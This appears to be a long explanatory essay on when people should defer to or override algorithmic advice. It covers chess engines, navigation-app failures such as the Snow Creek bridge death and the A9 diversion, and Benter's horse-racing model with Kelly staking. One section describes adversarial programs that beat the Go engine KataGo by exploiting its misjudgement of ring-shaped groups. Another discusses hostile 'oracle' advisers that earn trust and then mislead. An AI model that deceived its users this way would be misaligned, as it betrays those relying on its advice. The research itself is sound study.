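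The draws are weaker evidence than they appear, because sound play by both sides seems to lead to a draw. If it does, better analysis can't produce a win unless the opponent makes a mistake, and the opponent has an engine too. A fair test would match leading correspondence players against an unattended engine with the same hardware and the same number of days to think. Edwards's examples can't replace that test, since he is a champion who chose them from his own games. He may be right that people can still help by planning very long manoeuvres or by choosing which openings the engine should spend a week analysing. But at the top level this help has almost stopped producing wins, and a player who merely prefers a different move from the engine's should assume that the engine is right.

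### When the engine stops too soon

An engine's strength depends on how long it runs, and a player who relies on stored analysis may not know how long that was. In the eighth game of his world title defence against Peter Leko in October 2004, Vladimir Kramnik allowed the Marshall Gambit, a sharp opening that Leko favoured, and quickly played moves prepared at home. They led to a queen sacrifice and a pawn that seemed impossible to stop, but the position was lost for White. Leko, short of time and with no computer, found an attack on Kramnik's king and won in 32 moves.

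Writers at the time disagreed about how the preparation had gone wrong. According to the New York Sun's *Homework*, computer analysis appeared to prove that White was winning, but the position was too complicated for the computers. But in ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004), the commentator Mig Greengard reports that Fritz, a commercial engine, found the flaw in 20 seconds, although one line gave it trouble for a few minutes.

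Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, offered two explanations. Kramnik's team had dozens of lines to check and may have stopped a move or two early, when the next moves looked forced. Or they may have seen the problem and prepared a safer queen move, which Kramnik then forgot because the sacrifice was much more memorable. Fritz found the flaw quickly, which is evidence against the newspaper's version, although a flaw is easier to find when someone has set up the critical position. Nobody outside the team could tell which of Feist's explanations was right.

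Either way, Kramnik was relying on a conclusion when the conditions that had made it trustworthy were absent. Feist thought Kramnik might have seen the danger if he had worked out the moves at the board instead of relying on his preparation. According to The New York Sun, Leko spent 50 minutes on a move already known to theory, apparently because he suspected a prepared trap.

Longer searches and stronger engines have made this failure less likely. A player can also reduce the risk by recording how long the engine ran on each line and where it stopped, and by thinking afresh before playing a drastic prepared move, such as a queen sacrifice.

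### Good moves for a player who is on their own

An engine's evaluation of a move assumes perfect play afterwards. Correspondence players can come close to that because they can consult the engine again on the next move, but someone who studies with an engine and then plays without one cannot. If the engine's first choice wins only when the player finds four difficult moves, and they have a 70% chance of finding each one, they will find all four only 24% of the time. A move with a lower evaluation but an easier follow-up may serve them better.

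Barthelemy tries to measure how hard a principal variation is to follow. At each step, the model looks at the gap Δ between the evaluations of the best and second-best moves. The chance of finding the best move is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ stands for the player's skill. Barthelemy sets it at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners, so a beginner often misses even a difference worth a pawn. Multiplying the probabilities along the variation gives P, the chance of finding every move in it, including the opponent's. The *entropy* of the variation is then −log₂ P. A sequence of completely obvious moves has an entropy of 0 bits, and eight half-moves (four by each side) that are all coin flips between two options have an entropy of 8.

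For example, if the best move is better by 20 centipawns at each of eight half-moves, an expert has about a 36% chance of finding the whole sequence and a beginner less than 1%. The entropy is about 1.5 bits for the expert and 6.9 bits for the beginner. Barthelemy treats 4 bits as roughly the limit of what people can comfortably handle.

The study applied this to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. In 64% of them, neither side was ahead by as much as a pawn. Simulated experts most often faced variations above 4 bits in these positions, while simulated beginners faced them almost everywhere, including where one side had a large advantage.

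These results were calculated from a formula and assumed skill levels, and no beginners took part. The formula rates a choice between two equally good moves as maximally hard, even though either would do. Entropy therefore overstates the danger in quiet positions where many moves are fine. It is most informative when small losses at each step add up, or when an expert would consider the gap between moves large but a beginner would not see it.

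Even an adviser with perfect knowledge of chess would need to know something about people to help a person win. Miller and colleagues point out that two positions can both be draws with best play, while one is trivial to hold and the other puts a human under severe pressure.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested how much a strong chess engine gains by adapting to weaker players. Each team paired a strong engine with a weaker program trained to imitate human players, and chance decided which of the two made each move. Against a team led by Leela, a leading neural-network engine, an engine that chose moves purely to help its weak partner scored 57%, while one that chose moves purely to trip up the other team's weak partner scored 62.5%.

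Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the uneven spread of early chess computers to study their effect on players who had few human training partners. Training with the computers made these players better, but it did not teach them to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make those mistakes.

A more ambitious approach is to teach people what an engine has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that correspond to plans. They kept those that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another program could learn from examples. They then turned these into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters.

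In one position, most players would capture a pawn near the enemy king. AlphaZero retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which according to its analysis is the only way to keep an advantage. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four grandmasters chose its moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The group was small, and practice with the puzzles could explain some of the gain. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it doesn't show whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. Still, at least some of an engine's advantage comes from ideas that people can understand, and a player who understands one no longer has to defer to the engine on that point.

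### Opponents who look for the engine's weak spot

KataGo is the strongest open-source engine for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones. It plays far better than any human, but researchers led by Tony Wang trained another program, an *adversary*, that beat it in 97% of games. Amateurs can easily defeat the adversary, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, so its wins over KataGo did not come from being good at Go.

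Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, explain how this could happen. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only how to beat that opponent. It could test how KataGo's network responded to any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It found that KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo plays as if such a group were safe until the adversary captures it. People can quickly learn to see the danger, and a human expert can reproduce the attack without a computer.

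More search does not fix the problem. KataGo's strength depends on how many "visits" its search makes before each move, and it is already superhuman at about 64. The original adversary won 97% of its games against a version that used 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo could learn to defend itself. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the known attack to its training, and the resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. The researchers also ran a kind of arms race, with nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo trained against it. Then they trained fresh adversaries against the improved versions:

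| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversaries differ from row to row, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. They show that each defence lost to an opponent it had not met before, and that these opponents took fairly little computing power to produce. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what had gone into the version it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences between them are minor to a person, but what KataGo had learned about one shape did not reliably carry over to another.

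A third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. An engine that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistake.

KataGo remains an excellent guide for reviewing an ordinary game, because the ring-shaped groups it misjudges rarely come up unless an opponent aims for them. Its track record is much less relevant to a player whose opponent knows how to exploit this weakness. Even an amateur who has learned about it could then be right to override KataGo.

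This differs from a broken-leg case, where the person knows a fact that the model lacks. KataGo receives the whole board as input, including the threatened stones, so a user can't find this kind of failure by asking what information is missing. Asking a second engine may not help either, because Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in several Go programs, and engines that share it could agree and both be wrong.

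### Advisers who may want you to lose

The engine advice discussed so far was sometimes wrong but never deliberately misleading. Miller and colleagues propose using chess to study advice that might be. In their proposal, a player receives advice from a program, or "oracle", that is far stronger than both players. The oracle is either friendly, meaning it is designed to help the player win, or hostile, meaning it is designed to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which kind they have.

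A player should sometimes follow advice blindly even if it probably comes from an enemy. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors, and a friendly adviser points to the right door while a hostile one points to a wrong door. Guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so the player should follow the adviser if there is more than a 10% chance that it is friendly. The same logic applies in chess. Suppose following a friendly adviser wins 99% of games and following a hostile one wins none. A player with an even chance of winning alone should follow blindly only if the chance that the adviser is friendly is above about 51%. For a player with a 2% chance of winning alone, that threshold drops to about 2%.

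The interesting cases are those in which blind trust would be worse than no advice, so the player gains only by telling good suggestions from bad. A hostile oracle has to offer moves that look good but fail later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended terrible ones. It may also need to give strong advice first to win trust. A friendly oracle may do better to suggest a slightly weaker move that the player can recognise as sound, because the best move may look strange. It can't prove its good intentions by talking to the player, because a hostile oracle could say the same things.

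Miller and colleagues suggest training such oracles by AlphaZero's method, with programs in all the roles at first and human players later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggests. This would show when the advice changes a decision, and how likely the oracle must be to be friendly before listening to it is worthwhile. Miller and colleagues report no experiment, but they also suggest a version in which several advisers, some of them hostile, argue in front of the player.

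*Deception Chess*, an online project from late 2023, tried something similar with human advisers. In the first game, a weak player, Alex, played a computer of moderate strength with help from three stronger players. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. They discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

Alex won, but put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. Alex had focused on judging moves rather than people, treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, and avoided risky positions. This seems to have worked reasonably well. One drawback was that late in the game, everyone distrusted the honest adviser's simple winning line because it involved giving up material.

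Luck played a large part. The honest adviser once supported a queen move that was a serious mistake. A liar, who thought the move was good, argued against it by claiming, without believing it, that the queen might get trapped. The queen really was at risk, and Alex avoided the mistake because of the lie. The same liar had planned to gain Alex's trust and betray it later, but the computer opponent played so badly that the game ended first.

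In the second game, a near-beginner with advisers rated around 1900 lost after capturing a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted that the capture was a blunder. The player was short of time, sometimes misread chess notation, and had not realised that there were two liars. The wider gap in skill may also have made good advice harder to recognise, since the honest adviser could not explain long sequences of moves to someone who could barely follow them. The organiser never arranged a third game, and the first two differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the skill gap.

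## Navigation apps

A navigation app has incomplete information about the road, unlike a chess engine, which receives the whole board as input. The app's data cover traffic many miles beyond the driver's view but may lack a sign or locked gate that the driver can see. Drivers therefore have good reason to follow the app while checking its directions against what they see. Most of its mistakes delay drivers by a few minutes, but a few have led to deaths, and an error that reaches thousands of phones at once can cut off a village.

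### What the app and the driver have to go on

The app treats the map as a network of short road segments, estimates how long each will take to drive, and searches for the route with the lowest total. It has to predict speeds as well as measure them, because a driver may not reach a segment for another half hour. *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, a report in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, lists anonymous data from users' phones and information from partners such as public bodies among the sources for Google Maps. Even someone who has driven the same streets for thirty years has no way of knowing that a lorry broke down across town ten minutes ago.

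Suppose a commuter's usual road takes 25 minutes and another road takes 30. On one day in ten, an accident adds 20 minutes to the usual road. A commuter who always takes the usual road averages 27 minutes. If an app detects every accident and recommends the other road only on those days, a commuter who follows it averages 25.5 minutes.

If the app also reports a nonexistent accident on one in twenty clear days, about 31% of its detours are pointless, but a driver who follows them all still averages only 25.7 minutes. With these numbers, the detour is worth taking whenever the chance that the accident is real is above 25%, because a needless detour adds 5 minutes, while a real jam takes 15 minutes longer than the detour.

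Drivers find it hard to learn from experience whether a navigation app's detours save time, since they drive only one of the two possible routes on each trip. After a detour on an empty back road, a commuter can't tell whether the app saved 15 minutes or wasted 5.

Drivers can judge the road directly ahead better than the app can. In Wingate, North Carolina, residents told WSOC-TV that an ambulance kept hitting a dead end on a gravel road, although a sign at the entrance reads "Dead End Private Road". Neighbours had repeatedly tried to get the road removed from the map. The station ran its own test and confirmed that Google was sending drivers that way (*‘Man could have died’*). The sign was better evidence than the app's directions, but a crew in a hurry may not stop to compare them.

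### Drivers who go their own way

Local knowledge should help most when the app's data lacks it, as in a broken-leg case. For example, the data may not include a street market that will block the square this morning. A driver who avoids a road because it is always slow at five o'clock is probably not adding information, because the recorded speeds already reflect the daily jam, and the app may have recommended the road despite it.

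Early field research offers more evidence on why drivers leave the recommended route than on whether they benefit from doing so. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) describes two such studies. Hipp and colleagues (2010) compared several in-car devices on the same route and found that they could not account for preferences the driver had not entered or recognise when a driver had left the route on purpose. The devices also lacked live traffic data, which most later systems have. Brown and Laurier (2012) observed and interviewed drivers who used such devices in everyday life and found that the drivers wanted more choice of route.

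A driver who leaves the app's route may not be trying to save time. Someone who prefers a slower road because it is simpler or prettier is overriding the app's recommendation without disputing its time estimate, so counting that trip as underreliance would be a mistake.

Even for drivers who want to save time, it is hard to measure how much following the app helps. A researcher can record how long the chosen route took but has to estimate how long the rejected one would have taken, and the obvious estimate is the app's own prediction. If that prediction was too optimistic, a sensible deviation will seem to have wasted time. Drivers also choose when to deviate. Those who deviate only when they have information the app lacks may save time on those trips, but that doesn't mean they should deviate more often.

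### News reports of disasters

Lin and colleagues studied accidents involving navigation devices. They asked police departments and US safety agencies for records but found no suitable database, so they searched the LexisNexis news archive for English-language stories from 2010 onwards. They found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicate reports, they had 158 separate incidents.

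Two researchers with training in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by its seriousness, type and technological cause, among other things. They drew up the categories together, using ten articles, and tested their agreement on 40 more. For the technological cause, their Cohen's kappa was 0.79, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. They left a category blank when the article gave too little information, and identified a cause in about 120 incidents:

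| Technological cause | Incidents | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong road attributes | 64 | 53% |
| Unclear or misleading instructions or display | 18 | 15% |
| Unsuitable or poorly explained route preference | 18 | 15% |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 | 7% |
| Address matched to the wrong location | 7 | 6% |
| Missing or wrong roads or other objects | 5 | 4% |

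An attribute is a fact about a road other than its position. In 30 of the 64 cases, or about a quarter of all incidents with a known cause, the problem was a physical characteristic such as the road's width or surface. In another 17 it was the clearance under a bridge, which matters to lorry drivers but not to most car drivers. The maps usually had the road in the right place but lacked the information the app needed to avoid sending that vehicle along it.

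Some of these drivers could have seen the danger and went on anyway. One woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." Others had little chance to notice in time. A Canadian couple in Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which took them onto a barely maintained road. They were stuck there for 49 days, and the husband died. Choosing the route themselves did not protect them, because the option indicated distance but not risk.

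Checking the app again does not always help either. Three drivers ended up on railway tracks running beside a road. Navigation software often shifts the displayed position to the nearest road to correct for small errors in the satellite signal. Lin and colleagues think this probably happened here, in which case the screen would have shown the drivers on the road. One of them drove about ten kilometres along the tracks and jumped out before a train destroyed the car.

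Fifty-two people died in 44 or 45 of the 158 incidents (the study gives both figures). Not all of them died because a driver deferred to bad directions. Distraction, which can occur even when the directions are correct, played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, including one in which a driver hit and killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

When the researchers could tell whether a driver was local, about 78% of the incidents involved drivers from outside the area. This suggests that local knowledge protects people, although visitors also use navigation more. If visitors made 78% of all trips with a navigation device, their risk per trip would be no greater than that of locals. The researchers also could not classify 37% of the drivers, which further weakens the comparison.

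To calculate a rate of harm, we would need to count all such incidents and all trips with a navigation device, and newspapers supply neither number. They tend to report deaths more readily than minor damage, and stories about foolish drivers are popular. But an accident with no surviving witness may never be reported as a navigation accident. To judge whether the devices make driving more dangerous, we would also have to know what would have happened without them. Drivers got lost and looked down at paper maps too, and Lin and colleagues point out that navigation has probably saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency help.

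The types of crash are more informative than their number. Crashes into buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42% of the crashes in the news reports, but less than 2% of those in a representative sample of US police reports. Selective reporting could explain some of that gap, but we would also expect a gap if the devices were sending large vehicles down roads that were too narrow or had too little clearance for them.

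Maps can also leave out the danger of crime. OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* collects news stories from February 2025 about visitors to Rio de Janeiro whose apps directed them into areas controlled by drug gangs, where several people were shot dead. Streets in these areas can look ordinary to tourists, who may not recognize the danger in time.

### The bridge at Snow Creek

Philip Paxson died on 30 September 2022 on the way home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, a drive that should have taken ten minutes. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reports that he was driving through an unfamiliar neighbourhood and that, according to his family, Google Maps directed him across a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His car fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, and he drowned.

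The night was dark and rainy, and state troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the edge. Barricades normally blocked the bridge but were missing because of vandalism, according to the highway patrol, as reported by Mahoning Matters, an American local news site. Neither the state nor the local authorities maintained the bridge, and the company that developed the area no longer existed.

People nearby had known about the danger for years. The lawsuit includes emails from a Hickory resident who used the app's correction feature in September 2020 to warn Google that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. WCNC Charlotte, a local television station, reports that the same person complained again two months later. In November 2020, Google confirmed by email that it had received the report and was reviewing it. The family claims that Google then did nothing. WCNC Charlotte also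 looked at screenshots in which MapQuest, a rival app, showed a gap in the road at the bridge and Google Maps did not.

The family's lawyers argue that Google could have found the error on its own, because its traffic data should have shown that nobody had driven across the bridge since 2013. A lack of traffic would be strong evidence on a busy road but is easier to miss on a quiet residential street, because a system that looks mainly for delays may treat an empty road as one without problems. But once a resident had reported the collapse, the missing traffic was an easy way to check the report.

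Paxson's widow filed a negligence suit in the Superior Court of Wake County on 19 September 2023 against Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the alleged owners of the bridge and the land around it. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement by the family's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, says that Google Maps still showed the bridge as passable after Google had learned of the death. No court had ruled on the claims when these accounts appeared, so their description of Google's conduct is the family's side of the case.

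Paxson relied too much on the app, but it is hard to fault his judgement. Apps are right about bridges almost every time, and he had no particular reason to doubt this one. In daylight he would probably have seen the gap and stopped, but at night, in the rain and without barricades, he had no practical way to check the route himself. Residents knew about the gap, but their reports could protect him only if Google acted on them.

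### One error on thousands of phones

On a Friday in September 2026, Google Maps began to show part of the A9, the main road through Perthshire in Scotland, as closed, although it was open. The app sent drivers onto a winding single-track road between Dunkeld and Pitlochry, and the problem lasted all weekend. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that residents of three villages could not get out. According to Kurir, the diverted traffic included campervans, vehicles with trailers and a large bus. When two vehicles met where there was no room to pass, one had to reverse.

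Joanne Boyne, who lives in the area, usually takes ten minutes to drive the just under five kilometres to her parents' house. That weekend it took her 45, according to 24ur, a Slovenian news site relaying the BBC's reporting. Her parents did not feel safe even going for a walk, and villagers worried that an ambulance or fire engine would not get through. Boyne could understand why people had followed the app, but not why they drove so fast on a narrow road with blind bends. Drivers can reasonably accept an app's route and still decide for themselves how to drive it.

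When Google wrongly showed the A9 as closed, Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, told drivers that the road was open and that they should not take the diversion. Google removed the false closure and blamed a technical problem. In an earlier case, The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, reported that traffic had poured through Perthshire villages because Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 as closed. One man said this had gone on for at least a month, even though Google had been told that the road was open. A local councillor linked the problem to work to realign the carriageway.

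Loupia recalls a similar error in May 2025, when Google Maps showed open stretches of German motorway as closed. In another case, drivers commuting on a Tuesday morning saw a closure on the A3 between Niedernhausen and Wiesbaden. *Tisuće vozača skrenulo s autoceste zbog jedne pogreške*, a report in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, says that many left the motorway and caused queues at the exits and on nearby roads. Police confirmed that the motorway had been open throughout. Several drivers had phoned them to ask whether the closure was over, a sensible check because the police had their own information about the road.

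Watching other drivers is a much poorer check, because their errors are correlated if they all use the same app. A long line of cars leaving the motorway then provides little more evidence that the road ahead is closed than a single car would, though a driver who sees it may take it as confirmation.

A simple example shows how advice that helps the first drivers can hurt everyone once enough people follow it. Suppose the main road always takes 20 minutes, while a side road takes 10 + n/20 minutes when n cars use it:

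| Cars on the side road | Time on the side road | Each driver, compared with the main road | All of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 minutes | saves 5 minutes | save 500 minutes |
| 200 | 20 minutes | no difference | no difference |
| 500 | 35 minutes | loses 15 minutes | lose 7,500 minutes |

The total saving is 10n − n²/20 minutes, which is largest when n is 100. The next driver to switch would still save almost 5 minutes, but would delay each of the other 100 by a twentieth of a minute, or 5 minutes in all. Beyond that point, each driver who switches causes more delay to those already on the side road than they save themselves, and at 200 cars nobody saves any time. An app that always gives each driver the fastest route will tend to bring about this result, even with perfect data. People who live along the side road end up worse off, because their drive has doubled from 10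 minutes to 20 and they were never delayed on the main road.

With accurate live speeds, the app should at least stop recommending the side road at about 200 cars, because the main road is then just as fast. But if the software wrongly treats the main road as closed, it will keep sending cars to the side road however slow that becomes. This may partly explain why the Scottish diversion lasted for days while the side road took more than four times as long as usual.

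A research team at the University of St. Gallen collected 90 news reports of traffic disruption by navigation apps between 2010 and 2023. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an account by the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the work, reports that half of the disruptions were traffic jams and a third involved heavy vehicles passing through, often on unsuitable roads. The usual response was local, such as closing a residential street to through traffic. The researchers argue that this mostly moves the cars to the next neighbourhood. Like Lin and colleagues' 158 reports, these 90 show what newspapers covered but not how often such incidents happen.

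The team would like the companies to change their routing algorithms. They also suggest that apps tell drivers more about each route and let them choose, so that a lorry driver could decide to spend ten more minutes in a jam to spare a quiet street. Some drivers might do so, but in the two-road example, everyone who stays on the main road out of consideration leaves the side road a little faster and more tempting for the others. Better information could help more with errors like the one on the A9. If the app showed where a closure report came from and when someone last confirmed it, drivers would have some basis for doubting it.

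### Does regular use weaken spatial memory?

People who always follow directions may learn less about the places they pass through, and so become worse at noticing a bad route. Researchers have similarly worried that doctors lose skills when they rely on diagnostic software. Lin and colleagues review evidence about navigation from three quite different kinds of study.

In a laboratory experiment by Gardony and colleagues (2013), participants found their way through a simulated environment. The results suggest that navigational aids can impair people's ability to take in information about their surroundings and keep their bearings. The study's title offers divided attention as the explanation, meaning that people who are attending to the aid have less attention left for the place. An experiment like this can show what happens during a journey with an aid, but not that years of use damage the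 ability itself. Someone who remembers little of a guided trip might still learn the same streets perfectly well with the device off.

An ethnographic study by Leshed and colleagues (2008) found that people who drove with in-car navigation became disengaged from their surroundings. This fits the laboratory result and comes from ordinary driving, but it concerns attention, and the study did not test memory.

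Only the third study deals with long-term change. Aporta and Higgs (2005) looked at Inuit hunters, whose communities have navigated by traditional methods for thousands of years, and argued that satellite navigation had alienated many of them from those skills. A community can lose a skill this way without anyone's memory getting worse, because younger hunters may never learn it.

A convincing study of whether navigation apps weaken people's sense of direction would test the same people, with the app switched off, before and after years of using it to different degrees. Ideally, it would randomly assign some of them to do without the app. Comparing heavy and light users would not be enough, because people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use an app.

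## Betting models and forecasting programs

Every bet ends in a payout or a loss, whereas a driver who takes a detour never learns how long the other road would have taken. Someone who bets on a model's advice can therefore judge the model by its results without understanding its picks. But a model that is accurate in general can still be wrong about the bets it recommends, and an impressive record can be the product of luck that takes thousands of bets to detect.

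### Bill Benter's horse-racing model

Bill Benter, an American gambler, began betting on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model in the 1980s. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* puts the proceeds at close to a billion dollars. Benter's report *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (2008, first published in 1994) explains how the system worked and describes significant profits over five years of real betting.

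The system starts by estimating each horse's chance of winning from facts such as its past performances, its jockey and the conditions of the race. Each fact has a weight, and the weighted facts add up to a score V for each horse. A *logit model* then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

f_i = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

A computer picks the weights that best fit the results of past races.

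Benter then combined these estimates with the public's. In Hong Kong, all the bets on a race go into a pool, the track takes a cut, and the people who backed the winner share the rest. The odds therefore reveal what the public thinks. If a fifth of the money is on one horse, the public in effect gives it a 20% chance. A second logit model merges the two estimates:

c_i = exp(α ln f_i + β ln π_i) / Σ_j exp(α ln f_j + β ln π_j),

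where f_i is the model's probability for horse i, π_i is the public's, and c_i is the combined one. Past results determine α and β, the weights on the two sources. These have to be races that played no part in building the first model, because a model looks better than it really is on the races that shaped it and would get too much weight.

In a three-horse race, for example, the public's probabilities might be 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model's 40%, 20% and 40%. With both weights at 0.5, the combined probabilities are about 46%, 25% and 29%. The third horse's combined probability is higher than the public's 20% but well below the model's 40%.

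Benter measured accuracy with a version of R² that compares the log-likelihood of the actual results under a set of estimates with their log-likelihood if every horse had an equal chance. It is 0 for estimates no better than equal chances and 1 for perfect certainty about every winner. The report gives these figures:

| Source combined with the public odds | Public odds alone | Source alone | Combined |
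|---|---|---|---|
| Benter's main model | 0.1218 | 0.1245 | 0.1396 |
| A simpler model with nine factors | 0.1237 | 0.1016 | 0.1327 |
| Picks of about 48 newspaper tipsters | 0.1237 | 0.1014 | 0.1239 |

The main model was barely more accurate than the public, but combining the two was clearly more accurate than using either alone. In a field of ten, this seemingly small gain would raise the geometric mean, over many races, of the probability given to the eventual winner from about 13.2% to 13.8%. Benter considered a gain of this size enough for significant profits, because a gambler can skip most horses and bet only where the odds are wrong.

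The bottom two rows matter most for deciding whom to follow. The nine-factor model and the tipsters were equally accurate alone, and both were less accurate than the public. But the model added useful information to the odds, while the tipsters added almost none, presumably because the public had already read their tips. Someone who can see the odds should therefore consult the model and ignore the tipsters.

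### Why the model's favourite bets are suspect

A gambler using only the first model would bet on the horses to which it assigns a much higher chance of winning than the public does. In some cases, the model's estimate reflects something the public missed. In others, the public has information that the model lacks, such as that the horse looked lame before the race. The gambler would bet on both kinds of horse, so the bets that look best according to the model include a disproportionate share of its mistakes.

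This can happen even if the model is well calibrated overall. A quarter of all the horses it gives a 25% chance may win, but those the public rates at 20% may win less often than that, and those the public rates at 30% more often. The gambler bets only on the horses the public rates at 20%.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 horses a 25% chance each, while the public gives them 20%. The model's estimate is correct for 400 of them and the public's for the other 600. On average these horses win 22% of the time, so the model has found a real advantage, but it is two percentage points rather than the estimated five.

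Each lame horse is a broken-leg case, and bettors who know about it move the odds. The combined estimate uses those odds, so it corrects for lameness without the modeler having to find out which horses are lame. The weight on the public's estimate comes from thousands of past results, which makes this safer than letting someone override the model whenever a detail seems important.

### How much to stake

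Benter's stakes followed the *Kelly criterion*, named after John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs who published it in 1956. It gives the share of a gambler's money, or bankroll, that makes the bankroll grow fastest in the long run:

stake = (pO − 1) / (O − 1),

where p is the chance of winning and O is the decimal odds, meaning the total payout for each dollar staked.

At odds of 5 and a model probability of 0.25, the stake is 0.25 / 4, or 6.25% of the bankroll. A win increases the bankroll by 25% and a loss reduces it by 6.25%, so the expected logarithmic growth per bet is

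0.25 × ln 1.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.9375 ≈ +0.0074,

or about +0.7%. A hundred such bets would typically double the gambler's money. But if the true chance is only 0.20, the same stake gives

0.20 × ln 1.25 + 0.80 × ln 0.9375 ≈ −0.0070,

and a hundred bets would typically halve it. An error of five percentage points, hardly noticeable in any one race, decides whether the gambler prospers or goes broke.

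If the true chance is 0.20, the bet is fair, since it pays five times the stake one time in five. The bankroll still shrinks because gains and losses compound. One win and four losses multiply it by 1.25 × 0.9375⁴, or about 0.97.

The 1,000 horses that won 22% of the time fall between these cases. Betting on them at odds of 5 earns an average profit of 10 cents per dollar staked, but a gambler who trusts the model's estimate of 25% and stakes 6.25% of the bankroll each time will still lose about 0.1% of it per bet. A gambler who corrects for the model's overconfidence and uses 22% will stake 2.5% on the same horses and gain about 0.1% per bet.

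Many gamblers protect themselves by staking half of what the formula recommends. In the first example, halving the stake keeps about three quarters of the growth if the model is right and cuts the loss by about three quarters if the true chance is 0.20. People can do something similar with other advice when a decision is a matter of degree, by acting on the advice less than they would if they fully trusted it.

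These examples leave out the track's cut. If the track keeps 17% of the pool, a horse that attracts a fifth of the money pays 4.15 times the stake rather than 5, and a bet on it breaks even only if its true chance of winning is about 24%. A bettor who is only slightly more accurate than the public therefore can't profit on most horses.

### How long a record has to be

Consider a model that picks bets at even odds, where a win earns one unit and a loss costs one. If it wins 51% of the time, it has a 2% edge, earning 0.02 units per bet on average. The result of a single bet has a standard deviation of about 1 unit, so the total after n bets has a standard deviation of about √n. For the expected profit to stand two standard errors above zero, we need

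0.02n = 2√n, so √n = 100 and n = 10,000.

A model with a true 2% edge should be ahead by 200 units after 10,000 one-unit bets at even odds, with a standard error of 100 units. It therefore has only about a 50% chance of being at least two standard errors above zero. A model with a 5% edge has the same chance after 1,600 bets. At decimal odds of 5, where results vary more, a model with a 2% edge needs about 41,000 bets.

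People who sell betting tips rarely have records like this. Among a thousand sellers with no skill, around 28 will win at least 60 of 100 even-odds bets by chance, and these are the sellers who have a good record to advertise. A buyer who sees only their records can't tell them from sellers with a real edge.

Unaudited records of betting tips can mislead because the seller can leave out losing tips or quote odds that were available only briefly. A seller can even produce a perfect record that the recipient can verify. The seller writes to 1,024 people, tells half that one team will win and half that the other will, and then repeats this with only those who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row. A useful record lists every tip, with a time stamp from before the event and the odds a customer could have got.

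Even an honest record can mislead customers, because their bets change the odds. If a betting pool holds $1,000,000, including $200,000 on one horse, a win by that horse returns $5 for every $1 bet, ignoring the track's cut. Backing it is profitable on average if its true chance of winning is 22%. But if customers who buy the tip add $50,000, the return falls to $4.20, and they lose about 8 cents per dollar on average.

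The market may also have changed since the model earned its record. The Hong Kong Jockey Club began to publish large amounts of racing data so that ordinary gamblers could compete with the computer teams, and imitators used Benter's report as a manual. Idol Horse's *Pro punters, computer teams and what those late price moves really mean* describes how teams split up and members took their knowledge with them, so many of today's models rest on very similar principles. The odds now reflect much of the information that Benter's model used and the public once lacked, so the same model could stop making a profit even if its predictions were as accurate as ever.

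### Programs that forecast the news

Benter's model could only forecast horse races. Newer programs use large language models to search for news and estimate the probability of almost any public event, from car sales to court rulings. Many compete on Metaculus, a forecasting website. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. No AI had won the contest before.

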